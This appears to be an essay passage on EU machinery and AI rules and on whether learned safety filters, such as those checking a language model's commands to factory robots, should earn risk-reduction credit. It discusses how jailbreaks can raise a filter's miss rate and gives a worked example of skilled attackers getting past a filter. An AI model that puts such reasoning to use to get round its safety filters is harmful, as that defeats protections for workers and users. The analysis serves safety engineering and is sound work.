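The deadline for the detailed AI requirements is August 2028, according to Ståhl and Romani (2026) in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*. They give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person stepping out from behind boxes and keeps no record that anyone could use to find the cause. Manufacturers can follow the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani object that standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee. Outside assessment becomes compulsory in January 2027, so assessors may have to judge learned components without those requirements for up to 19 months.

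The regulation applies to machinery and related products, so it probably doesn't cover a filter on an ordinary chatbot. But a filter that checks a language model's commands to a factory robot might well count as a safety component.

### Should a learned filter earn any credit?

Standards that forbid AI in safety functions in effect give learned parts no credit for reducing risk. The argument for this is that a filter's miss rate can rise overnight if somebody publishes a jailbreak, but its probability of failure on demand (PFD) looks fixed once someone enters it in a calculation. A company that has relied on the old figure may already have removed other protections or released a more dangerous model. If learned parts get no credit, engineers have to make the system safe enough without counting on the filter, and any protection it adds is extra.

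The opposing view is that a measured figure is better than none. Even the milder version of Anthropic's first filter stopped most of the automated jailbreak attempts that the model alone would have answered, so a calculation that counts that effect as zero is wrong. Such a calculation also gives a company no reason to choose a strong filter over a weak one. For some outputs, such as advice in ordinary language, a filter may be the only practical barrier that leaves the model useful.

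The rule for relief valves suggests a compromise in which a filter gets a cautious default credit, raised only when the operator has evidence from its own product. This seems reasonable for accidents and for users who make little effort to evade the filter, because tests can sample these cases fairly well. Against skilled attackers, however, the filter should get credit only for the time it gives staff to respond.

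Suppose a service's ordinary users cause 1,000 demands on the filter each year, and skilled attackers cause ten. If the operator applies a measured PFD of 0.001 to all of them, it will expect about one miss a year. But if the skilled attackers have already found a way through, the filter will miss about 11, and the ten extra misses are probably the most harmful.
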